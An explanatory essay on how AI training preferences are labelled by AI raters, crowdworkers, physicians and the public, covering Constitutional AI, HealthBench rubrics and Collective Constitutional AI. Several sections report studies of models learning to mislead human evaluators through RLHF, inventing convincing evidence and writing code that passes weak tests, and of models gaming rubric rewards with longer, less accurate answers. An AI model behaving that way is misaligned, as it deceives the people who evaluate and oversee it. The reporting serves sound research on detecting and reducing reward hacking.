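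Anthropic's researchers tested AI raters on 438 pairs of answers that the researchers had written themselves. Language models that reasoned before choosing were almost as accurate as a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and the trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match it. Because the researchers had also decided which answers were right, the test measured how well a model could apply the developer's judgement. That is the right standard for what Coyne calls extension, but it does not measure agreement with users.

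Bai and colleagues warn that reducing the need for human labels also makes it easier to release a model that people have barely observed. Crowdworkers who spend weeks trying to provoke an assistant notice things that their instructions don't mention.

### Whose preferences an AI rater applies

The most obvious influence comes from whoever writes the principles. Bai and colleagues chose theirs in what they call a fairly ad hoc way, for research purposes, and thought that a wider group should develop later versions. Other projects have pursued this idea by asking the public. The choice of principles also determined how often each concern would count. Many of the 16 principles were quite similar and dealt with harmfulness in general, so a principle drawn at random was more likely to address general harmfulness than a specific concern. If two principles favour different answers, the winner of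 that comparison depends on which principle is drawn.

The feedback model's own training also affects its labels. A base model interprets "wise" or "polite" using associations from the text it was trained on. The version that reasoned before choosing was a helpful assistant trained on crowdworkers' judgements, so those workers indirectly influenced labels counted as AI-made. Users had little influence, since crowdworkers or a language model wrote the harmful prompts and no one with a real request judged the replies.

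In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how much discretion written principles leave to the rater. They had GPT-4o judge pairs of answers from two datasets of human safety judgements (Anthropic's harmlessness data and PKU-SafeRLHF) against 21 principles, one at a time. The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of pairs. On the rest, either every principle that favoured an answer favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either.

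When principles conflict, the rater's choice shows which one it prioritizes. Buyl and colleagues used these choices to rank the principles for each rater, then compared the rankings with those implied by the human labels. They measured disagreement as essentially the share of pairs of principles that two raters rank in opposite order. This share is 0% for identical rankings and would average 50% for random ones.

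| Rater compared with the general human labels | Anthropic harmlessness data | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 16% |
| Llama-3 8B reward model, trained on those labels | 14% | 16% |
| Human raters asked only about safety | – | 32% |
| Human raters asked only about helpfulness | – | 26% |

On Anthropic's data, the three AI models had fairly similar priorities. They mostly put supporting democracy, human rights and non-Western views near the top, while the human labels gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty. A developer who replaces human raters with a model can therefore change which principles take priority without changing the list itself.

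The last two rows of the table make this less alarming. On PKU-SafeRLHF, asking people to judge only safety or only helpfulness, rather than which answer was better overall, changed the raters' apparent priorities at least as much as replacing the people with an AI model did. Wording the question carefully may matter as much as choosing who answers it.

These results are also limited because GPT-4o decided which answer each principle favoured and was then tested as a rater itself. When the principles agreed, GPT-4o's choices contradicted them less than 1% of the time, while the human labels in Anthropic's data did so 29% of the time. Buyl and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's near-perfect score to this double role. Some of the 29% may also be cases where people understood a principle differently from GPT-4o. All of the models tested are now old, so the particular rankings may not hold for current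 ones.

### Checking the labels in public datasets

It is hard to establish how much AI companies rely on AI raters today. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) notes that most developers of leading models do not disclose their preference pairs. Anthropic has described its process in general terms, saying in a public explanation of Claude's constitution (quoted by Buyl and colleagues) that the model sees one principle at a time but sees each one many times during training. Rewards based on rubrics work similarly.

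Djuhera and colleagues examined five public datasets that researchers often use for DPO. In one of them, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 had scored the answers. In another, HelpSteer, the preferred answer was the one with the higher average score. They ran every pair through an independent reward model built on Llama 3 8B. In four of the datasets, the answer labeled as preferred got the higher score only 70% to 80% of the time. The match was closer in the fifth, which contains only programming tasks, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature makes the worse answer easier to spot.

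The reward model can also be wrong, so the remaining 20% to 30% is not an error rate. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so it is normal for a second rater to disagree with a quarter of the labels. Some pairs also contain nearly identical answers, particularly in HelpSteer, where most reward differences were close to zero. The audit shows that a recorded preference is often one of several defensible judgments, but it does not show that AI labels are worse than human ones.

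Djuhera and colleagues then built a new dataset, UltraMix, from pairs on which the reward model agreed with the recorded choice. It has 30% fewer pairs than TuluDPO, the best of the original five datasets. Training on it raised the average score across 14 benchmarks from 54.0 to 56.0 for a Llama model and from 59.6 to 62.1 for a Qwen model. A first version, filtered mainly by prompt quality and the reward model's scores, gained only 0.2 points for Llama and 0.9 for Qwen. Most of the improvement came after the researchers added more mathematics, code and instruction-following examples.

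The benchmarks test abilities such as solving mathematical problems and writing working code, and don't measure which answers users prefer. Dropping contested pairs may be harmless for these abilities, but on matters of taste the same filter would discard a user's genuine preference whenever it conflicted with the reward model's ranking.

### When the labels come from a weaker model

An AI rater may be less capable than the model it helps to train. Le, Cao and colleagues studied this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), using pairs of reward models, a small "teacher" with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and a "student" with 8 billion. They trained the teacher on half of a preference dataset, had it label the other half, and trained the student on those labels. They tested the student on new examples from the same dataset and on two other datasets that were supposed to measure the same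 general quality. They used three datasets for helpfulness and three for harmlessness.

One Llama student model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data was 3.1 percentage points more accurate than its teacher on that data, but no more accurate than its teacher on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset. A developer who tested only on Anthropic's data would have missed that the improvement did not carry over.

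Students trained by the plain method beat their teachers in 22 of the 24 tests on other datasets, so "fail" is too strong a word for the overall pattern. Their average gain over their teachers was about 2.4 points across all 24 tests, compared with 1.2 points on their own datasets. But they scored lower than a strong model trained on the datasets' recorded labels, by an average of 1.0 point on their own dataset and 6.4 points on the others.

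About 1.2 of those 6.4 points were lost because of the weak teacher's labels. The other 5.2 were still lost when a strong model learned from the original labels and was then applied to a different dataset. Most of the loss therefore comes from differences between the datasets, which can include the prompts, the style of the answers, and the raters' instructions and standards. Le and colleagues did not separate these causes. The original labels did not all come from people, since one of the six datasets, UltraFeedback, was labeled by AI. Replacing AI raters with people would not solve the problem if those people still judged a narrow set of prompts under one set of guidelines.

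Le and colleagues suspected that training on weak labels makes the student lose some of the general knowledge it had picked up earlier. Their remedy, ANCHOR, resembles the penalty for drifting in reinforcement learning. It keeps a frozen copy of the student from before this training, and adds a term to the loss:

preference loss + λ · (distance from the frozen copy)

The distance is the average squared difference between the two models' internal representations of the answers, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. ANCHOR reduced the shortfall on other datasets from 6.4 to about 5.5 points and removed nearly all of the part due to weak labels. It helped greatly in some cases. For example, a Llama student trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset beat its teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data by 1.5 points under the plain method and by 8.2 with ANCHOR. But the equivalent Qwen student scored 2.6 points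 below its teacher with ANCHOR, which was worse than under the plain method.

These experiments are better evidence about a small model copying a dataset than about a large model applying written principles. The teachers were reward models that had learned the patterns of one dataset, whereas Constitutional AI's feedback model read a principle each time it gave feedback. A constitution might transfer better for that reason, or it might produce a dataset with narrow patterns of its own.

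### Agreement among AI judges and disagreement among people

Privacy is hard for an AI rater to judge because people differ in what they mind sharing. In *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges*, Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write one response to each of 90 scenarios in which a chatbot had to complete a task using material that contained private information. Ninety-four participants in the United States each rated five responses on how helpful they were and whether they respected privacy norms and the participant's own privacy preferences. Five language models, including GPT-5, answered the same questions five times for every scenario.

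| Who was compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with one another | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.36 |
| Each AI judge with its own repeated answers | Krippendorff's alpha | above 0.88 |
| The five AI judges with one another | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.78 |
| Each AI judge with participants' average ratings | Spearman correlation | 0.24 to 0.68 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and is 1 if they match and 0 if they are unrelated. The AI judges therefore agreed with one another far more than people did, but were mediocre at predicting people's average opinion.

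Participants liked most of the responses, and in 83% of evaluations they said that their own privacy preferences had been respected. They disagreed about particular details. In one scenario, GPT-5 wrote to a childcare support network and included the children's names. Three participants thought this violated privacy norms and their own preferences, while two found it acceptable because the details were relevant to the request. An AI judge that gives this message a single score will therefore disagree with some of them. The AI judges also sometimes overlooked exposed credit card details, which is harder to defend as a matter of taste.

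The correlations look slightly better after allowing for the small number of people behind each average. If the reliability of one participant's rating is roughly 0.36, the reliability of an average of five is about 0.74 (5 × 0.36 / (1 + 4 × 0.36)). Even a judge whose ratings exactly matched the whole population's average would then correlate with these averages at only about 0.86, the square root of 0.74. By that standard, the best AI judge's 0.68 is respectable, but the worst judge's 0.24 is still poor.

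A developer might use the better AI judges to compare two models across many scenarios, just as the film assessors in Lu and colleagues' study could rank algorithms while misjudging single films. But the judges cannot supply the spread of opinion. Running the same model five times, or asking four more models, produces more agreement and hardly any of the variety found among five people. This consistency is misleading when AI ratings are meant to provide evidence about opinion.

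Participants in Wu and colleagues' study imagined themselves in somebody else's situation when they judged the answers, with no childcare problem or credit card of their own at stake. The study therefore compares AI judges with potential users, and people whose own secrets were involved might have been stricter or more consistent.

### Simulating one person

If people disagree, a developer could try to build an AI rater for each of them. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did this by showing a language model examples of one person's earlier judgements and asking it to predict the next. The 4,200 judgements came from 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of chatbot replies from Anthropic's early data for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and could choose either reply or "neutral".

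PersonaJudge first predicts whether the person would express a preference at all. If so, it then predicts which reply they would prefer. For each annotator, He and colleagues drew one to eight examples from a pool of 40 judgements and tested the predictions on the other 60. They tried four language models. Some versions also received a log of what the person had looked at on the screen, or a transcript of them explaining their choices while watching a replay of their session.

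The best result was 9.9 percentage points more accurate than the same kind of AI judge without any information about the person. Explanations helped most. Screen logs were cheaper to collect but often made predictions worse. With 1,260 test judgements for each quality, chance alone is unlikely to produce a gain this large, but it is the best result from many combinations, so developers should expect a smaller gain.

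Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports almost no benefit from similar information. Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, had participants talk to two unnamed models about whatever mattered to them and then compare the two, so they were users judging answers to their own prompts. In total, 23,707 people in Britain and the United States cast 50,769 votes with a clear winner. Methods that used measurable features of the conversations predicted the winner about 66% of the time. Prolific then had an AI judge read both sets of answers, and adding the person's own past reasoning changed its accuracy by about one point.

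The two studies measure accuracy differently. Prolific's 66% covers only votes with a winner, whereas PersonaJudge's accuracy also includes correct predictions of "neutral". Suppose someone calls 30 pairs out of 100 neutral. An AI judge that always picks a side, and is right on 66% of the other 70, will match this person about 46 times. If the person's history helps it identify ten of the neutral verdicts and changes nothing else, it will match about 56 times. Its accuracy will have risen by ten points, but it will be no better at predicting which answer the person prefers.

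Both studies found evidence of something like this. He and colleagues found that how often a person chose "neutral" was fairly stable across the two tasks, with a correlation of 0.73, though only ten people had done both. Prolific found that a person's history helped predict whether they would name a winner at all. Given one decisive vote and one tie, the chance of correctly telling which was which rose from 56% to between 65% and 70% when the person's history was used.

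PersonaJudge could also draw on more history, with 40 judgements from every annotator, some with detailed spoken explanations. In Prolific's analysis of how people judge, fewer than half of the participants had made two or more comparisons, and about a tenth had made five or more. PersonaJudge's annotators had also been trained and were judging other people's conversations, so they may have applied more explicit and predictable criteria than someone deciding which answer helped them.

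Prolific's 66% might be close to the limit for any method, given how often the people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed their own choices. Prolific says it has not run a retest and so cannot tell inconsistent choices from real preferences that its methods missed. It also has a commercial interest in its finding that AI models cannot replace human participants, although its report is frank about failed attempts. In one, a language model explained people's choices in terms such as whether an answer committed to a recommendation. These explanations sounded convincing only because the model already knew which side had won. When Prolific scored conversations on the same qualities without revealing the winner, adding the scores made predictions 1.4 points worse.

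A simulated rater also needs the real person's judgements before it can imitate them. PersonaJudge's most useful input is a spoken explanation of each choice, which takes far more effort than clicking on an answer, and few chatbot users would provide it. For those who did, the AI rater could extend their judgements to new pairs of answers. A developer would have to score the rater separately on the pairs where the user named a winner to find out whether it had learned the user's preferences or only how often they call a tie.

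## Experts as raters: physicians and written scoring criteria

Predicting which answer a user would choose is useful only if the user can recognize a good answer. A father asking about fever medicine for his daughter can tell whether a reply is clear, but he would probably need a physician to tell him whether the dose is safe for her weight. In cases like this, developers want a third party's judgement because it differs from the user's.

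### Approval from people who cannot check

If the people approving answers cannot check them, training may reward a model for sounding right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using small models that are now long out of date. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice, and in the other it wrote a program.

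For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests.

The researchers then asked people to judge the answers the models gave to 250 questions per task before and after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per reading question, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program.

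| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after training, but correctness barely improved. When defending wrong answers, the models trained on the reading task invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote, and the code was harder to read. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, so carelessness does not explain the evaluators' errors.

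However, the reading experiment had serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026) and found that the reward models never saw the text that the questions were about. The model in training saw only the opening of the text, and GPT-4o estimated that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. As a result, the model could still learn to be persuasive but could hardly learn to answer correctly.

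Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, full texts, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer model and shortened the texts again, accuracy fell back to near chance but the reward hacking did not return, so the shortened texts alone do not explain the original result. They did not retest the other two setups or repeat the human evaluation. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault, because its code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions.

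The 2024 figures are therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary preference training makes models misleading, but better evidence about what happens when the source of the reward cannot check the facts. Hiring experts is one remedy, but expertise does not supply missing information, so a physician who doesn't know the child's weight still cannot check the dose.

### How physicians wrote and applied HealthBench's criteria

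OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, is the best-known attempt to put physicians' judgement into a form that a model can apply. It evaluates models' answers to health questions but does not itself train models. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. It contains 5,000 conversations on seven themes and scores answers on five aspects of quality. A subset of 1,000 harder conversations helps show where models still fail.

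The physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, listing what a good answer should do or avoid, rather than choosing between pairs of answers. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at about 48,000 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. An AI model, GPT-4.1, then judges whether an answer meets each criterion.

This is similar to Constitutional AI, except that a specialist decides the criteria for each conversation. The judge can reuse the physician's list to score answers from any later model. But the physician doesn't see those answers, so an error that nobody anticipated may not lower the model's score.

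To check the AI judge, OpenAI also had physicians grade answers against 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the resulting 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. Each case paired one answer with one criterion and usually had two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

That is a fairly high rate of disagreement for yes-or-no questions. The physicians said "met" 77% of the time, and two people who said "met" at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. Correcting for chance gives a kappa of just under 0.4. As a judge, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, with an average F1 of 0.71. It can therefore stand in for a second physician, but two physicians often reach different verdicts.

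Choosing physicians more carefully would do little to reduce disagreement. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case, and could reflect real differences of judgement or physicians who would have given a different verdict on another day.

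The odds that physicians disagreed were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous as when it contained no uncertainty. Questions that medicine has not settled produced no extra disagreement. Perhaps physicians can agree that an answer should admit uncertainty, while disagreeing about how to respond when a patient leaves out a detail such as their age. But missing context explained only about 3% of the variation, so supplying it would remove only a small part of the disagreement.

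### Recent scores

OpenAI has a newer benchmark, HealthBench Professional, for clinicians' own work. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported the following scores in April 2026.

| Who wrote the answers | HealthBench Professional score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
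| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |

OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it. About a third of the examples came from physicians who were trying to expose models' weaknesses, and OpenAI included extra difficult conversations. A score of 59 therefore doesn't mean a model gets 59% of ordinary clinical questions right.

In June 2026, The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, available to free users, had matched OpenAI's more expensive reasoning models on both benchmarks. These results also came from OpenAI, and Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* noted that nobody had independently verified them.

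Physicians score below models on a test designed by physicians. One possible reason is that physicians write what they think the reader needs, while a rubric gives credit for every point on its list and so may favour longer answers. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. For the June update, OpenAI also had a separate panel of physicians directly compare GPT-5.5 Instant's answers with physicians' answers, across 3,500 responses, and the panel rated the model higher for accuracy, communication and completeness. The panel members were also physicians, so the comparison does not show which answers patients would have found more useful.

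### Turning criteria into a reward

To turn the judge's verdicts into a reward, Gunjal and colleagues, who worked at Scale AI, used the formula

r(x, y) = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of criteria, c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it does not, and w is that criterion's weight. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a listed pitfall. The result lies between 0 and 1 and replaces the reward model's score in reinforcement learning.

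One question in their medical dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the problem too fast is dangerous. The table applies the dataset's rubric to two invented answers. The short one recommends 150 mEq and explains why in a sentence. The long one works through the patient's results and warns about correcting too fast, but then recommends the full 780 mEq.

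| Criterion | Weight | Short answer, 150 mEq | Long answer, 780 mEq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the standard formula | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Explains what the base deficit indicates | 0.3 | No | Yes |
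| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Total out of 5.3** | | **2.6 (0.49)** | **2.9 (0.55)** |

The long answer scores higher even though it recommends five times the reference dose. Every criterion is reasonable, but when the scores are added up, several harmless details can offset a dangerous error.

The training algorithm can magnify such a small lead. Gunjal and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same question, 16 in this case, and each answer's score is compared with the others':

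advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If the group contained only the two answers above, their advantages would be −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0 and 1.

### What the criteria added

Language models, not physicians, wrote the criteria for most of these experiments, using reference answers to produce an average of 7.5 per question. After training on medical questions, the best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than a model whose reward was an AI judge's overall rating out of ten. A version trained on science questions scored 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test. Both gains are relative, not in percentage points.

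In the best version, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave a single rating out of ten, which replaced the weighted sum. The judge therefore decided how much each criterion mattered. This may avoid some mistakes like the one in the table, but it makes the reward harder to inspect.

In another experiment, the researchers trained on about 3,500 of HealthBench's own conversations and tested on 1,000 others, which let them compare physicians' criteria with ones written by a model.

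| Training signal | Score on the held-out conversations |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written criteria, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written criteria | 34.8% |
| AI-written criteria, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Just giving the judge a reference answer produced about two-thirds of the improvement from 23.9% to 35.9%. Criteria written without a reference answer did barely better, although the paper describes their advantage as significant. Expert knowledge therefore seems to matter more than whether a physician writes the criteria. A developer might need physicians only to write or approve one good answer per question, which would be cheaper.

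All of these models had 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and in the main HealthBench test, so some of the gains may come from learning what that judge rewards. The multiple-choice result is a useful check because the questions have right answers, but it is weak evidence of whether the models gave patients better advice. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) also cites a study in which training on both rubrics for open-ended questions and automatic checks for questions with fixed answers worked better than training on either alone.

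### Ways to game a rubric

A model can exploit a weak judge by writing answers that only appear to meet the criteria. A stronger judge makes this harder, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a model can also exploit the rubric itself. Even if the judge applies every criterion correctly, the model can gain points by meeting more criteria while its answers become less accurate, relevant or concise in ways the rubric doesn't cover.

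According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), a judge using the study's rubric preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including specific content, such as the fact that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. Training raised the share of these criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, largely because answers became longer and contained more claims. The answers did worse on criteria about what to leave out.

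The judges without a rubric were also AI models and may have their own biases. Still, this is the same problem as in the bicarbonate example, on a larger scale. Criteria that penalize errors should help, but they are hard to write. When Gunjal and colleagues removed these "pitfall" criteria from their AI-written rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that a useful pitfall criterion has to anticipate the mistakes a model is likely to make, which often takes human expertise. Physicians may therefore be more useful for listing dangerous errors than for listing facts to include.

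Researchers have also looked for ways to detect this behaviour during training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to see when a model began to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family every 20 training steps. A constant difference may only mean that one judge generally gives higher scores, but a growing difference suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge.

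To reduce the problem, the method randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so the list the model trains on varies. But because both judges use the same rubric, comparing them can miss a fault in it. For example, if no criterion concerns length, both judges may reward a long answer equally. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faulty rubrics before training.

### When the expert and the user want different things

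A rubric that no model could game might still not describe the answer a patient or parent wants. A physician may want an answer about a child's fever to cover dose, hydration, drug interactions, warning signs and when to seek help. The child's father may want only the dose and the one symptom that means he should take the child to hospital. He could be wrong to want so little, because a short answer might leave out a risk he doesn't know about.

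Medical training does not settle every question about how to grade an answer. Whether an answer hedges too much, for instance, depends partly on what the reader needs. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the criteria that physicians had graded against, and the majority label was normative, rather than factual or procedural, for 70% of them. The models' labels agreed only moderately, so the exact share is uncertain. In Coyne's terms, a physician's judgement is strong evidence about whether a dose is safe and weaker evidence about how much detail patients want.

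*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes SearchLLM, a model trained to write search answers for the Chinese social platform RedNote. The preferences used in training came from expert annotators rather than searchers, despite the title. The researchers used the annotators' scores and comparisons to calibrate AI judges. One group of annotators saw only the query and the answer, which was meant to reflect the user's experience. Another group also saw the AI judge's reasoning and the evidence it cited. Senior experts settled conflicts between the groups.

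Annotators form a more independent view when they can't see the judge's reasoning, but they still don't know why someone searched. Users had some influence over the prompts, because the training data included queries they had complained about.

The reward system directly addresses the conflict between completeness and brevity. It has one set of scores for basic requirements, such as factual accuracy and consistency, and another for qualities such as richness and conciseness. The final reward is

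R = B · U

where U is a weighted average of the quality scores. B is a geometric mean of the basic scores, which falls sharply when any of them is close to zero, so a richer answer earns little if it fails a basic requirement. This would help with the bicarbonate example if the correct dose counted as a basic requirement.

The protection is weaker when there are many requirements, and Wu and colleagues list nine. If all nine count equally, an answer that completely fails one and fully meets the other eight still keeps about 60% of its reward under their settings. A developer who considers a wrong dose unacceptable would need a stricter rule.

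With simpler rewards, richness rose early in training while conciseness fell. The combined formula improved both by the end, with richness rising from 0.92 to 0.98 and usability, which includes conciseness, from 0.79 to 0.91. The AI judges gave these scores, but annotators who compared answers to 1,000 queries also preferred the new model. It seems a model can become more complete and easier to use, at least up to a point.

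The researchers collected only behavioural data from searchers. They gave each version of the model a random 10% of RedNote's traffic. Compared with the previous model, the new one increased the share of sessions in which people stayed on the answer for more than five seconds by 1.03% and reduced the rate of immediate repeat searches by 2.81%. Fewer people scrolled past the answer within a second and a half.

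Because the assignment was random, the new model probably caused these changes. It is less clear what the changes show about preferences. Someone may spend longer on an answer because it is useful or because the important part is hard to find, and may stop searching because they are satisfied or because they have given up. RedNote's users did not say which answer they preferred, whereas Bing's searchers marked results as good or bad.

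A better test for health questions would have physicians remove the unsafe answers and patients choose among the rest. SearchLLM's formula could combine their judgments, with B coming from physicians and U from patients. The test would also show how often patients prefer an answer that physicians consider safe but incomplete.

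## Members of the public and affected people as raters

Some developers have asked members of the public questions that a physician's training does little to answer, like whether a chatbot should take sides in politics, or how much an AI assistant may reveal about one person in an email to another.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a sample of Americans to supply the principles for a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they did it.

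A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the American population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers could not balance the sample by race because they could use only the traits the company tracked. They also excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, since a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They expected the exclusion to cause little bias because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But a chatbot's behaviour can also affect the roughly two in five who had not.

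Participants used a version of Polis, an online tool in which people vote on one another's statements. They knew the results would become rules for training a chatbot. They could agree with a statement, disagree or pass, and had to vote on 30 before adding their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, including one about putting marginalized communities first and one about protecting free speech even when it might offend. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

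The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything. The statement would be relevant to an AI agent that can send email.

They did not simply keep the statements with the most votes. Polis sorts people into groups by how they vote, and here it found two, one nearly twice the size of the other. A statement's score, called group-aware consensus, is the product of the two groups' rates of agreement:

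score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose 90% of each group agrees with one statement, while a second has the support of everyone in the larger group but only 70% of the smaller one. Both have about 90% support overall, but the first scores 0.81 and the second scores 0.70, below the 0.723 cutoff for inclusion in the constitution.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants chose govern everyone. This is only partly right, because a statement needed agreement from at least 72.3% of each group to reach 0.723, so the smaller group could block something the larger one wanted. However, this protects only the groups that the software finds. If a tenth of the people in each group share a disability and all oppose a statement about it, the statement can still score 0.81 and pass.

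Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. They merged overlapping statements and reworded the list as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They weighted all the statements equally, though participants probably cared about some more than others, and left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

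Participants mostly agreed with one another. On the median statement, the shares agreeing and disagreeing were 75 percentage points apart (for example, 85% agreeing and 10% disagreeing). Huang and colleagues think this suggests that public input could bridge partisan divides. The agreement may also reflect how general the statements were. Few people object to a respectful AI, but people may disagree about whether a particular answer is respectful. The researchers acknowledge that high-level agreement can hide such differences.

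About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, easily understood answers and adapting to people with disabilities. It also focused more on what a model should do and less on what it should avoid. Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. Both learned helpfulness from the same human judgements, so the public did not influence that part of the training.

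The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. On BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question leaves out necessary information, the public model was less biased in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. It was also more likely to answer controversial questions that evidence can settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

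The public model's answers to political questions were less like the public's than the other model's were. OpinionQA compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of Americans across the political spectrum, and the public model matched every group 2 to 3 percentage points less well. The researchers think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion, in line with its principles on impartiality. People can have strong political opinions and still want a chatbot to keep out of politics, so following the public's wishes is a different aim from imitating its opinions.

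Contractors from Surge AI, not the participants, compared the models in conversation and found hardly any difference. The only statistically significant gap was 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. The paper calls the measure that showed this gap harmfulness in one place and harmlessness in another, so it is unclear which model did better on it.

In the evaluation, the 1,002 participants were not asked whether the model behaved as they had wanted. The evaluation also did not measure how well the model followed each principle, a question that *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write constitutions, described as not yet investigated.

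### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI asked people to judge answers instead of writing principles. Its Model Spec, a public document first published in 2024, sets out how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentions earlier pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which influenced some of the Spec's wording. For a further exercise, described in *Collective alignment* (August 2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. They all had to be able to read English but could explain their judgements in their own language.

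Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. One sample prompt, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*, is a request for a steamy novella about honeymooners in Santorini. Participants ranked four answers to each prompt, explained their ranking and wrote their own criteria for a good answer. GPT-4o wrote one of the answers, and OpenAI generated the other three to represent different opinions about how to respond.

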